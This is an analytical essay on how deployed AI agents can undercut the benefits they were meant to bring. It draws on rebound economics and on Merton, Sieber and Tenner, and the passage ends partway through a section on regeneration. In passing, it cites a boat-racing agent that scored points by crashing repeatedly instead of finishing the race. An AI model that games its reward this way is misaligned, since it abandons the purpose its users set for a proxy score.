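# How deployed AI agents can defeat their own purposes: a classification and the evidence for it

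## What it means for an AI agent to defeat its own purpose

An AI agent is a software system that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools or acting on accounts, with little human input between steps. People deploy agents to get some benefit, most often to save time. An agent defeats its own purpose when using it has effects that cancel the benefit or turn it into a loss. For example, an email agent might make replies so quick to write that an office spends more time on email than before. Sociologists, economists and historians of technology have classified such effects since 1936.

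There is no agreed definition of an agent. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, describe one as anything that can perceive and act on an environment "in a goal-directed and autonomous way". In their example, an agent asked for a better mobile phone contract retrieves a list from a price-comparison site, selects a contract, authorises the switch and cancels the old one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, set working conditions for their catalogue of 30 products without choosing between definitions. A product had to run with minimal oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad objective, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. ChatGPT Agent, the Perplexity Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio all qualified.

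An agent's tools determine what it can act on, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) explains, while its configuration determines its autonomy, or how far it runs without a person. The same model with the same mailbox access can therefore draft replies for approval or send them without review. If a person directs each step, "assistant" is a better word than "agent".

Deployers mostly want agents to raise productivity. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents already in use or in pilot. Of the 66 who gave their reasons, 80% named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and 12% named lower risk. The teams they interviewed commonly measured the gain by comparing the total time a task took with and without the agent, which suits tasks such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians.

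The right measure depends on the agent's purpose. A tutoring agent should leave the pupil able to do the work unaided, so the number of exercises completed with its help is a poor measure. An agent that applies for jobs should be judged by whether the job seeker gets an offer, however many applications it sends. An agent that books appointments for thousands of people must be judged partly on how well it distributes the available slots among them. In each case, the intended purpose is the benefit that the deployers said the agent would bring, or clearly meant it to bring, described in measurable terms.

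### Offset and reversal

An imaginary office worker answers 40 emails a day at six minutes each, which takes four hours. An agent that reads each thread and drafts the reply cuts the worker's time to two minutes per email. If nothing else changes, 40 replies take 80 minutes, so the expected saving is 160 minutes a day.

The number of replies may well rise, because quick answers prompt further questions, colleagues start copying in the person who always responds, and messages that were not worth a six-minute reply may be worth a two-minute one. If the worker is soon sending 90 replies a day, they take 180 minutes, and the saving is 60 minutes instead of 160. At 130 replies, the worker spends 260 minutes a day on email, 20 more than before using the agent.

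The offset is the share of the expected benefit that is lost:

offset = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ expected benefit)

| Replies a day, with the agent | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 160 | 0% |
| 90 | 180 | 60 | 62.5% |
| 120 | 240 | 0 | 100% |
| 130 | 260 | −20 | 112.5% |

Every row below the top one counts as self-defeat, provided that using the agent caused the extra replies. Self-defeat ranges from a partial loss of the benefit to a reversal (an offset above 100%), where the deployer does worse on the intended measure than without the agent. In this example, the agent cut the time per reply to a third, so the saving disappears when the volume triples to 120 replies. If the agent had only halved the time, the break-even point would have been 80 replies. A more effective agent allows a larger increase in replies before a reversal, though it may also cause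 a larger increase.

The measure comes from energy economics. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, express the rebound effect as the percentage of a forecast energy saving that consumer and market responses cancel out. If a better air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year and its owner's extra use adds 1, the rebound is 10%. They call an overall increase in consumption, the equivalent of a reversal, "backfire", as does the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC, 2007). Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire in the energy research. Their finding doesn't show what happens with email, but it is a reason not to assume that a visible rebound will grow into a reversal.

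Their measure counts only losses caused by people's responses, whereas the offset formula counts a shortfall from any cause. Suppose the agent turned out to need four minutes of the worker's time per reply instead of two. At 40 replies, the saving would be 80 minutes and the offset 50%, even though nobody had changed their behaviour and only the forecast was wrong. A high offset is therefore a reason to look for self-defeat, but establishing self-defeat requires evidence that people's responses caused the loss. Gillingham and colleagues require the same of energy studies under the heading "No Causality, No Rebound".

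### Side effects, trade-offs, malfunction and misuse

The historian Edward Tenner coined the term "revenge effects" for technologies that undo their own benefits. In an example quoted in Merrill's 1999 review of his book *Why Things Bite Back*, a second, equally lethal cancer caused by chemotherapy is a revenge effect, but baldness is not. Baldness is a side effect, a drawback that comes with the benefit but does not reduce it. The email agent's subscription fee is also a side effect, and so are somewhat bland replies if the agent's purpose is to save time. If a firm deployed the agent to stay close to its clients, however, bland replies would reduce the benefit itself.

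Accounts of Tenner differ on how much of the benefit must be lost. Merrill describes consequences that partly cancel the advantage, while Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge* requires an actual reversal for at least a small group of users. An offset covers both because it measures how much of the benefit is lost.

In a trade-off, someone knowingly gives up one benefit for another. In Tenner's aviation example, reproduced by Farnam Street, safety rules that raise air fares are a trade-off. A rule requiring separate paid seats for infants would have a revenge effect if it led families to drive instead and more children died on the roads than the rule saved in the air. The same distinction applies to checking in the office. A firm that wants a person to read each draft before it goes out has already counted the reading in its two minutes, so only checking beyond the plan adds to the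 offset. Gabriel and colleagues describe the choice behind such plans: an assistant that seeks too little information before acting risks serious mistakes, and one that seeks too much loses the convenience its users wanted.

An agent malfunctions when it does its task badly. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it to people outside the in-house team. A better assistant would avoid that mistake but would not solve the email problem, where all 130 replies may be accurate and courteous.

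Some cases are harder to classify as malfunction or self-defeat. Gabriel and colleagues also describe an agent trained on a boat-racing game that earned more points by repeatedly crashing into objects than by finishing the race. The score was a poor proxy for the race, and pursuing a proxy at the expense of the purpose is a recognised route to self-defeat, even when nothing has malfunctioned. Errors can also be hard to classify. *Queue & AI* (2026) models workflows in which AI speeds up the first draft, but some mistakes slip past human review and return later as correction work. A single wrong reply is a malfunction, but a steady stream of corrections that uses up the time saved on drafting is better classed as self-defeat, because it results from ordinary use of an agent that everyone had judged good enough.

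Misuse is easier to distinguish from self-defeat. When a fraudster's agent sends thousands of convincing phishing messages, one of the dangers Gabriel and colleagues raise, the agent harms other people but does what the fraudster deployed it to do.

### Whose purpose counts

At 90 replies a day, the worker has lost most of the expected saving. But an employer who bought the agent to answer more customers would call the same day a success, because the worker sent more than twice as many replies in three-quarters of the time. If the worker instead stays at 40 replies and rests for the 160 minutes saved, the worker gets the whole benefit and the employer gets no extra output. Similarly, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) concludes from survey data that workers whose output quotas are fixed or slow to change use AI to cut their active working hours, a gain that standard productivity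 figures do not measure.

Gabriel and colleagues point out that any relationship between a person and an AI system also involves the system's developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. A vendor that charges by the message earns most from the worker who sends 130 messages. Tenner described a precedent in *Why Things Bite Back*, an interview with the magazine Invention & Technology. Networked computers were supposed to give buyers a paperless office, but paper use multiplied, and the sellers did well. Xerox had promoted the paperless idea but soon recognised that its business was documents, and Hewlett-Packard made laser printers faster.

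Colleagues also have to read the worker's 50 additional replies. If each takes a minute and a half, they lose 75 minutes a day in total so that one person can save 60. Anyone measuring only the worker will report a gain. *Queue & AI* makes the same point about whole organisations: average savings per task overstate the benefit when rework shifts to other people. Daniel Angus, who studies digital media at the Queensland University of Technology, argues that the labour of email was always more in scanning, sorting and deciding than in writing, and that "when everything arrives polished, everything looks important". This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it identifies work for recipients that timing only the sender would miss.

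Burglar alarms in Philadelphia in the early 1990s are a better-measured example of this structure. Over three years, according to Tenner's figures as quoted in Merrill's review, only 3,000 of 157,000 calls from automatic systems were real, and the false ones took up the equivalent of 58 full-time police officers. The alarms made their owners safer but may not have made the city as a whole safer, though Tenner offers the effect on crime elsewhere only as a possibility. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI, that competent agents acting rationally for their own users can produce poor outcomes for the group.

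Economists have a good objection to treating any of these offsets as harm. Someone who drives more after buying an efficient car does so because the extra trips are worth making. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound usually improves welfare, and that it does net damage only when the harm to other people exceeds the private gain. Likewise, the 50 extra replies may be worth more to the worker than the 100 minutes they took. The argument is convincing when people choose the extra activity freely and bear its burdens themselves. Email doesn't meet either condition very well, since recipients have to spend time reading the replies, and a worker whose colleagues now expect an answer within the hour has little choice about sending one. The objection does limit what a reversal can prove, because a deployer who is worse off on the intended measure may still be better off overall.

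### Time span and the comparison without the agent

In the first week with the agent, the worker probably still sends about 40 replies, and a trial that ended that Friday would show a saving of 160 minutes. The extra mail builds up gradually as other people notice the faster answers and adjust. Some effects also appear only after a technology spreads. Tenner's example in the Invention & Technology interview is that once enough cars have alarms, thieves may turn to taking cars from their drivers at gunpoint. An agent's benefits can also take time to appear, since firms often need years to reorganise work around a new tool.

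A longer trial is harder to interpret because workloads also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the firm was growing and the worker would have faced 60 replies a day even without the agent. Those replies would have taken 360 minutes without it and 120 minutes with it, so the expected saving is 240 minutes. If the worker instead handles 90 replies with the agent, they take 180 minutes and the actual saving is 180, an offset of 25%. Using last year's 40 replies as the baseline would give an offset of 62.5%, but that figure wrongly attributes the effect of the firm's growth to the agent.

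*2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, compared 10,584 users' activity in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, and no category of work took less time. Fortune (2026) repeated the report's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads". But the comparison did not include a group of similar people who didn't use AI, and people may well adopt such tools just as their work is increasing. The conclusion also seems at odds with ActivTrak's wider data set, in which the average workday shortened by nine minutes between 2023 and 2025.

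Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, did have such a group. They followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly given Microsoft 365 Copilot, an early assistant that could summarise threads and draft messages on request. Workers with access spent 1.3 hours a week less on email, from an average of 11.7, and those who became regular users because they had access spent 3.6 hours less. These regular users answered about as many conversations as they would have otherwise, 13.8 a week against 14.1, so there was no sign of the growth in replies that the imaginary example depends on.

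The randomised result is far stronger evidence than the before-and-after result on whether the tool caused people to spend more time on email. But it applies to workers most of whose close colleagues lacked the tool. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the median participant had one close colleague with access. Even in the better-supplied half of the sample, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. Any extra mail that Copilot users sent would also have reached colleagues in the comparison group, increasing the time they spent on email and hiding part of the effect. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about teams in which everyone can answer faster.

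## Older typologies of unintended and self-defeating consequences

*The Coal Question* (1865), by the economist William Stanley Jevons, is the classic statement of the pattern in the email example, where an easier task grows until it uses up the saving. Jevons warned that Britain would run short of cheap coal and lose its industrial lead. He argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase coal use, whereas some of his contemporaries expected them to stretch the supply. Burning less coal per ton of iron makes iron cheaper, so people buy more of it, and the trade ends up burning more coal than before.

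His most striking figures came from Scotland. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmakers there cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold. If both figures are right, iron output grew more than thirtyfold, and roughly a threefold increase would have been enough to cancel the saving.

Economists who study rebound call this kind of backfire the Jevons paradox. The Scottish figures compare only two dates, 1830 and 1863, so they don't show how much of the increase in coal use the better furnaces caused. Railways and shipyards would have wanted more iron by 1863 anyway. The ironmasters were trying to make iron cheaply, not to conserve coal, and they succeeded, so the increase was a loss only for someone who hoped to make the nation's coal last.

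### Merton: why people fail to foresee consequences

Jevons described a single mechanism. The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about unanticipated consequences in general in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), and sorted them by five reasons why nobody foresaw them.

The simplest cause of unintended consequences that Merton described is ignorance. People rarely know enough to predict everything an action will do, and finding out takes time they need for other things, so acting on partial knowledge is often sensible. Another cause is error, a mistake in judging the situation or choosing what to do about it. His main example was someone who repeats an action out of habit because it worked before, without noticing that circumstances have changed. He called a further cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the immediate result so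 much that they don't consider later ones.

Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Merton took his example from Max Weber's work on the Protestant ethic. Ascetic believers worked hard and spent little, so they accumulated wealth, and the wealth eroded their asceticism.

Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Merton observed that socialist agitation helped workers organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the trend Marx had forecast. In 1948 Merton described the reverse case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

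Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, describes Merton's scheme as a list of cognitive limits on anticipation and gives complexity its own entry, separate from ignorance. The word "cognitive" fits ignorance and error better than it fits basic values, because a person acting on basic values may be able to work out the consequences but refuse to weigh them.

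Merton's reasons do not distinguish one kind of outcome from another. The office in the email example could reach 130 replies a day because nobody knew how colleagues would react, or because a manager cared only about this month's saving, and it would lose the same amount of time either way. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen consequences can be good.

### Sieber: how an intervention turns into its opposite

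Sam Sieber, another sociologist, started from the outcome. His *Fatal Remedies* (1981) examines interventions that produce the opposite of their aim and sorts them by how this happens, using seven categories that Sieber called conversion mechanisms. Ronald Corwin's foreword illustrates the book's range with examples that include plea bargaining, the Vietnam War and Yosemite National Park on Labor Day weekend.

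Functional disruption occurs when an intervention stops something its own success depended on. For example, the US Forest Service suppressed natural fires, which had kept the undergrowth down. Lears recounts in *The Gremlin in the Machine* that dense thickets of young trees and brush grew up and fed fires that spread faster and burned hotter than earlier ones.

Grabosky's *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention* illustrates several other mechanisms. It cites Sieber but groups its cases under its own headings. Police stings can be an example of what Sieber called exploitation, where other people turn an intervention to contrary ends. Officers who pose as buyers of stolen goods also give burglars a customer, so the stings may increase the number of active burglars. Another mechanism is provocation, where the intervention makes people resist. Grabosky mentions research finding that deterrent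 regulation of nursing homes sometimes reduced compliance.

Classification causes harm through labels. If the authorities call a street dangerous, cautious people avoid it and people looking for trouble are drawn to it, until it becomes dangerous. Grabosky similarly argues that young people whom the authorities call delinquent may come to see themselves that way.

In goal displacement, people pursue a rule or measure instead of the purpose it was meant to serve. Merton described this in 1940, using the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. US officials ruled that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. The residence rule was presumably meant to test an applicant's attachment to the country, but the officials counted Balchen's absence against him even though he had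 been serving on an American expedition.

Overcommitment occurs when an intervention promises or attempts more than its resources allow. Grabosky cites Sieber's idea that expectations can rise beyond what an intervention can deliver, and that the rebound may leave matters worse than before. Yosemite on a holiday weekend seems to be another example, since opening a wilderness to everyone can draw more visitors than it can support.

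Placation satisfies the people demanding a solution, so they stop pressing for one while the problem remains. The political scientist Murray Edelman had made a similar argument about regulation in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that the existence of a regulator reassures the public, while the organised interests it regulates keep most of what they wanted.

Most of these cases lack a comparison group, but the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study had one. Beginning in the 1930s, it gave boys at risk of delinquency in the Boston area tutoring, recreation, health care and counselling. Joan McCord's 1978 follow-up compared them with the control group. According to Grabosky, the boys who had received help were more likely to offend and did worse on mortality, stress-related disease and signs of mental illness and alcoholism.

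The comparison is good evidence of a reversal, but it doesn't show how the reversal happened. McCord suggested that the help might have made the boys dependent, raised expectations that later life disappointed, or taught them to see themselves as people who needed help. Sieber would call the disappointed expectations overcommitment and the changed self-image classification. A researcher would need measurements of the boys' expectations and self-image taken during the programme to tell these explanations apart.

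### Tenner: how the problem returns

Sieber wrote mainly about policies and institutions, while Edward Tenner's *Why Things Bite Back* (1996) is about machines, medicines, chemicals and introduced species. In a reply to a reader in Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997), Tenner explained that he had considered a separate book on social interventions, but it "began to look like a book about everything" and would have made him the referee of dozens of political arguments.

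Tenner worked from cases towards a theory. In his earlier interview with the magazine, he recalled being struck that the first buyers of cars with antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers, who used the brakes to drive faster and in more dangerous conditions. He drew five types of revenge effect from many such cases and sorted them by the form the trouble takes when it comes back.

Rearranging effects move a problem to another place. Air conditioning cools a subway car by heating the air outside it, and can make the platform as much as 10 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Lears gives a larger example from the 1970s, when the owners of smelters and power plants built tall chimneys to meet strict emission standards and caused acid rain hundreds of miles away.

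Repeating effects occur when people do a task more often instead of gaining free time. Farnam Street gives the example of household appliances, which raised standards of cleanliness, so people spent as long on housework as before, or longer. Jevons described a similar result, but he could explain it by cheaper iron attracting buyers, whereas the owner of a washing machine may also do more laundry because other people now expect cleaner clothes.

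Recomplicating effects make a task harder as the technology improves. A touch-tone keypad is quicker than a rotary dial, but Merrill notes that voice menus and extra dialling codes can make callers spend longer on the keypad than people used to spend on the dial.

Regenerating effects multiply or revive the original problem. Pesticides and antibiotics do this when resistant insects or bacteria survive and breed. Merrill also repeats a more doubtful example from the Gulf War of 1991. There is some evidence that damage in Tel Aviv increased after Patriot missiles arrived, even though Iraq was launching fewer Scuds. Interceptions may have scattered more debris, but comparing damage before and after the Patriots arrived cannot rule out that the Scuds fell in different places.

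Recongesting effects occur when people fill the space that a technology opens. For example, drivers crowd a new ring road, and companies compete for radio spectrum. Farnam Street's summary of Tenner omits this type, although it depends more than any other type on how many people adopt the same solution.

Tenner argued that revenge effects had grown in the last hundred years because modern devices work as parts of systems. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part quickly affects the others. Lears cites Tenner's example that lifeguards can clear a packed beach when a storm approaches, but in a stadium with gates and turnstiles, one person's fall can start a panic that crushes others against a barrier.

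Tenner used the chemotherapy and infant-seat examples to distinguish revenge effects from side effects and trade-offs. Francis Spufford, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, summarised how a revenge effect happens: the action must first succeed and then set off a chain of causes, usually more than one cycle long, that works against that success.

Lears applies the distinction to office computers that helped firms lay off white-collar staff. If the firms bought the computers to cut costs, the layoffs were not a revenge effect, however badly the workers fared. The firms would have suffered a revenge effect if the remaining employees were too few or too demoralized to do the work.

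Spufford describes a case that is harder to classify. In the late 1970s, faster evacuation sharply reduced the number of Americans who died of head injuries before reaching hospital, and many more people with severe brain damage then needed daily care. This need is a side effect if the purpose was to prevent deaths on the way to hospital, but if the purpose was to return injured people to independent lives, it shows how far the programme fell short. Even then it is not a reversal, since most of these patients would otherwise have died.

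### Disputes over mechanism and purpose

Spufford's main criticism is that Tenner cannot identify a general mechanism behind revenge effects. The mechanism is clear for pesticides, since a beetle that survives the spray has the field to itself and natural selection therefore favors resistance. No comparable process favors telephone systems that get stuck in software loops. Spufford concedes that sorting cases into types explains something, but doubts that the biological and technological cases are the same phenomenon.

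Tight coupling doesn't resolve the problem he raises, because it helps explain why surprises spread through a system but not why they should work against the user's purpose in particular. The individual types are easier to defend, because each can have its own mechanism. For example, the heat that an air conditioner removes from a train has to go somewhere, and a faster road attracts drivers who would otherwise have stayed at home.

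Selection also operates outside biology. Grabosky cites the sociologist Gary Marx, who observed that strict enforcement of drug laws can remove amateur dealers and strengthen the market position of well-organised professionals. Someone predicting what a new device will do can use each of these mechanisms without a theory that unites them.

Spufford's second, more serious criticism is that whether an outcome counts as a revenge effect depends on how the observer describes the intention. One of Tenner's examples is that better equipment and sports medicine have made sport more boring. That is a revenge effect only if people introduced them to make sport more interesting, and not if they wanted to help athletes win or recover from injuries.

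Merton noted part of this difficulty in 1936, observing that people can present an accident as their plan after the event, like a rider who is thrown from a horse and claims to have been dismounting. He thought formal organisations were easier to study because they usually state their aims. Writing down the purpose before the results are known removes much of the room for reinterpretation that Spufford found in Tenner. But it can't settle a disagreement between parties who wanted different things from the start, like Jevons and the ironmasters.

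Evidence of cause matters for social interventions, as it does in energy studies. *Predicting What Will Happen When You Intervene*, a text on social interventions, reserves the term "self-defeat" for an intervention that helps its target by one route and harms the same target by another. For example, a social worker's help can improve parenting while making parents feel unable to act for themselves. If an unrelated cause makes parenting worse at the same time, the help may still have worked, in that parenting would have been even worse without it.

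Another objection came from Eugene Rosa, who taught Tenner's book to undergraduates at Washington State University. In a letter to Invention & Technology, he complained that Tenner gave too little attention to pleasant surprises and to predecessors such as Merton. Rosa argued that people are equally bad at predicting good and bad consequences, so a theory of surprise needs to cover both.

Tenner replied that he had needed to keep the book to a manageable length, and that James Burke's television series *Connections* already covered strange but positive connections. He also thought that good surprises differ in kind from revenge effects, because they reflect people's ability to respond creatively to the unexpected, while revenge effects reflect the limits of people's imagination about complex systems. This is a fair defence of the book's subject, but a collection of mostly bad surprises cannot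 show how often bad surprises occur.

### Disputes over foresight and rhetoric

The political scientist Frank de Zwart objects to treating "unanticipated" and "unintended" consequences as the same thing, a confusion that Merton helped to create. Merton's 1936 paper was about unanticipated consequences, but in *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used "unintended" as a synonym, and most social scientists followed him. People can foresee a result that they do not want. Doctors, for example, anticipate the side effects of the drugs they prescribe and accept them for the sake of the cure.

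De Zwart argues that governments often do the same. Under China's one-child policy, many families who wanted a son practised sex selection, and by 2010 there were 118 boys born for every 100 girls. De Zwart cites research by Susan Greenhalgh, who found that officials had anticipated the imbalance, went ahead with the policy and forbade scholars to discuss the problem. Writers commonly call the imbalance an unintended consequence, which suggests that it surprised the government. De Zwart instead calls results of this kind "permitted outcomes", and explaining them requires asking why someone accepted the risk.

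His argument applies less well to results that nobody organises. No single family chose the national sex ratio, and de Zwart accepts that a lack of foresight is normal when many people act separately. Organisations have more reason and means to look ahead, but recognising that an effect is possible is easier than estimating its size. A reader of *The Coal Question* could have expected efficient furnaces to increase the demand for coal without knowing whether the increase would cancel a tenth of the saving or all of it.

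The economist Albert Hirschman was suspicious of this whole style of argument. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined conservative responses to the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state, and found in each the claim that the reform would produce the opposite of what its supporters wanted. He called this the perversity thesis. He also identified the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger something already won. A perverse reform would have an offset above 100%, and a futile one an offset of about 100%. Jeopardy concerns damage to some other purpose, so the offset would not include it.

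Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they occur as often as people claim, partly because policymaking is repetitive and incremental, which gives governments a good chance to notice a bad effect and correct it. De Zwart replies that officials may notice the effect, or even expect it, and leave it alone.

Tenner's view was closer to Hirschman's than his title suggests. According to Merrill, Tenner thought that a growing revenge effect gives people reasons to become more vigilant, which limits the effect. But he rejected the stronger claim that such problems are only transitional. He said in the interview that technology is always in transition, and that companies with short product cycles keep changing it before anyone can see where the transition leads. A correction may be of little use if the product has already changed.

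Spufford also noticed that free-market enthusiasts use the idea politically. They like to believe that the world is too complicated for governments to plan, but they rarely apply the same doubt to private ventures. Hirschman's history and Spufford's remark are both reasons to ask anyone who predicts a reversal for a specific mechanism and for evidence that its effect is larger than the benefit.

### Where the typologies overlap

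Merton, Sieber and Tenner sorted cases by different criteria, so one case can fit all three schemes. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics too freely may be acting from immediate interest, in Merton's terms. The resistant bacteria that result are a regenerating effect in Tenner's scheme. If the drugs also kill harmless bacteria that had kept an infection in check, the case is an example of Sieber's functional disruption. Several patterns appear in only one of the schemes.

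| | Jevons (1865) | Merton (1936) | Sieber (1981) | Tenner (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by | Nothing; describes one mechanism | Why nobody foresaw the result | How an intervention turns into its opposite | How the problem returns |
| People do more of an activity that has become cheaper or easier | Rebound | – | – | Repeating |
| Demand exceeds capacity | – | – | Overcommitment | Recongesting |
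| A problem moves elsewhere | – | – | – | Rearranging |
| The remedy removes something useful | – | – | Functional disruption | Regenerating, as when pesticides kill a pest's predators |
| People or organisms adapt to the remedy | – | Self-defeating prediction | Provocation, exploitation | Regenerating |
| The means replaces the end | – | – | Goal displacement | – |
| A label or reassurance changes behaviour | – | – | Classification, placation | – |
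| The technology becomes harder to use | – | – | – | Recomplicating |
| Main omissions | Effects that do not work through cost | The form the consequence takes; harm that people foresaw | Why foresight failed; most everyday technology | Displaced goals and labels; most social policy |

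## A classification of self-defeating mechanisms for AI agents

Jevons, Sieber and Tenner described ways an improvement can undo itself, and most of these could also happen with AI agents. The six mechanisms in the table are a proposal assembled from the older schemes. Nobody has yet tested whether independent readers would sort real cases into them the same way. The table omits Merton's five reasons for poor foresight because any of them could lead to any of the six mechanisms.

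| Mechanism | What happens | Older categories it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | A task becomes cheaper, so people do more of it and the saving shrinks or vanishes | Jevons's coal argument; Tenner's repeating effects |
| Substitution | The agent moves a burden elsewhere, or replaces an activity that was doing needed work unnoticed | Tenner's rearranging effects; Sieber's functional disruption |
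| Recomplication | The system around the agent becomes harder to understand, check or maintain | Tenner's recomplicating effects |
| Regeneration | Other people or systems adapt to the agent, and the problem comes back | Tenner's regenerating effects; Sieber's provocation and exploitation |
| Congestion | Many users adopt the same remedy and crowd a limited capacity | Tenner's recongesting effects; Sieber's overcommitment |
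| Goal displacement | People or agents pursue a measure or procedure in place of the purpose | Goal displacement in Merton and Sieber |

Researchers have adapted parts of the older schemes to AI, but apparently never the whole set. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks whether cheaper machine evaluation would lead organisations to evaluate far more. *Expert Assessment* (2025) applies the concepts of direct and indirect rebound to AI's environmental impact. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) studies safety interventions in groups of language-model agents and draws on research into precautions that backfire, such as helmet rules in youth ice hockey that were associated with more aggressive play.

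### Rebound

As in the email example, when a task becomes cheaper, people request more of it, which uses up part of the saving. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), this effect, called a direct rebound, requires a gain in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people want noticeably more when the cost falls. An agent that prepares a company's annual tax return can't cause much rebound, because the company files only one return a year.

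Hill hypothesises that cheap machine evaluation will lead organisations to evaluate more, but only where they already have many things they would like to evaluate and where other costs don't dominate. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might then check all of them, or judge a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. Someone still has to gather the evidence, set the criteria and deal with exceptions, so a very low price per model call may leave the total cost of a usable evaluation almost unchanged.

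Suppose analysts at a consultancy write four market briefings a month, at ten hours each. An agent cuts the work to two hours per briefing, so the firm expects to save 32 hours a month. Partners then start asking for briefings before minor meetings, and the analysts now produce 15 a month. These take 30 hours, so the firm saves only 10 hours, and the extra briefings offset 69% of the expected saving.

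To detect the rebound, the firm would count the briefings and the hours spent on each, in teams with the agent and in similar teams without it. A steady count or an equal rise in both groups would rule out rebound.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that if a system can easily undo its agents' mistakes, its designers have less reason to prevent them. The paper compares this with risk compensation, the long-debated idea that drivers with seat belts or better brakes take more risks. If this is right, agents should make more mistakes, including those later undone, after developers add an undo feature, but the paper doesn't measure this.

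Economists also distinguish indirect rebounds, where people use a saving for something else. *Expert Assessment* includes a "spare time rebound effect", which arises from the hours AI saves. An analyst who fills those hours with other projects defeats the purpose of using AI only if the firm wanted shorter working days or lower energy use.

### Substitution

An agent can move a burden from its user to a colleague, to another task, or into a different form such as waiting. It can also replace an activity that was useful in a way nobody had noticed. Both count as substitution, but they need different measurements and repairs.

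A burden can shift to someone else only if they can't refuse it. Suppose a building firm gives its site managers an agent that turns voice notes into full incident reports. The managers save 20 minutes per report, but the reports grow from one page to six, and the safety office spends 25 minutes longer reading each one. The firm wanted to save staff time but now loses five minutes per report, an offset of 125%.

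To detect the moved burden, the firm has to add up the time of everyone who handles a report. If that total falls by as much as the managers' time does, no burden has moved within the firm. If an outside regulator had to do the extra reading instead, the firm would still save time, so this would be harm to someone else rather than self-defeat.

A plausible transfer of costs to other people may also fail to appear. In economic theory, if assistants help some customers avoid hidden fees, sellers will raise the basic price for everybody, including customers without an assistant. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market where language models played the renters, assistants and sellers. They forecast that unassisted renters would pay an extra $3.60 a day, but the increase in the simulation was about $0.40, too little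 to distinguish from zero.

Losing a hidden function is harder to spot. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that actions such as applying for a job or sending a message are valuable partly as signals. A letter that took an evening to write is evidence that the applicant wanted this particular job. Once agents can write thousands of such letters, an employer can no longer infer much from receiving one.

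Other hidden functions benefit the person doing the work. In a hypothetical care home, an agent writes the nurses' handover notes from monitoring records. The notes are accurate and take the nurses no time. But when the nurses wrote the notes themselves, they had to think about each resident, and they sometimes realised that someone had stopped eating. The home now catches fewer of these problems early, and grading the notes would not reveal this.

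A study could test this explanation by comparing how many problems staff catch early on wards with the agent and on wards without it. To choose that measurement, someone has to guess beforehand what function the task served, perhaps by asking what else happens while people do it. The explanation is wrong if staff catch as many problems early as before, or if the number falls equally on wards where nurses still write the notes.

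The building firm could fix its problem by limiting reports to one page. The care home would have to bring back the old activity or find another occasion for nurses to think about each resident. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to face a similar choice, and suggest that some may charge for each post to make posting informative again.

### Recomplication

An agent works through many steps, so an early error can spread to later steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that finding and fixing such errors can be slow, difficult and stressful, which works against the efficiency vendors promise. Even output that works can cause recomplication if people remain responsible for a system that grows more complicated faster than they can learn or simplify it.

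For example, a hotel group might have an agent that writes small automations for its booking system. Each one works and saves staff time. After a year there are 300 of them. When the group changes its cancellation policy, its staff spend two weeks finding out which automations depend on the old policy.

The added difficulty appears when somebody needs to change the system, so timing the agent as it writes each automation would miss it. The group could instead ask staff to make a comparable change every few months and record how long they take to make it safely. Steady times would rule out recomplication. An equal slowdown in a similar system that people maintain without an agent would also rule it out, since old software tends to become harder to change.

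Recomplication can look like a moved burden, because both create extra work away from where the agent saves time. At the building firm, the safety office already read reports, and the agent made that job take longer. At the hotel group, tracing dependencies among 300 automations was new work.

### Regeneration

Anyone who profits from the problem an agent solves has a reason to bring it back. When they notice that they are losing money or control, they change their methods until the problem returns, sometimes in a form that is harder to solve. They can do this only if they have the power to change something the agent depends on and enough time to learn what works. For example, Shahidi and colleagues expect that firms facing capable shopping agents may hide their prices in more sophisticated ways.

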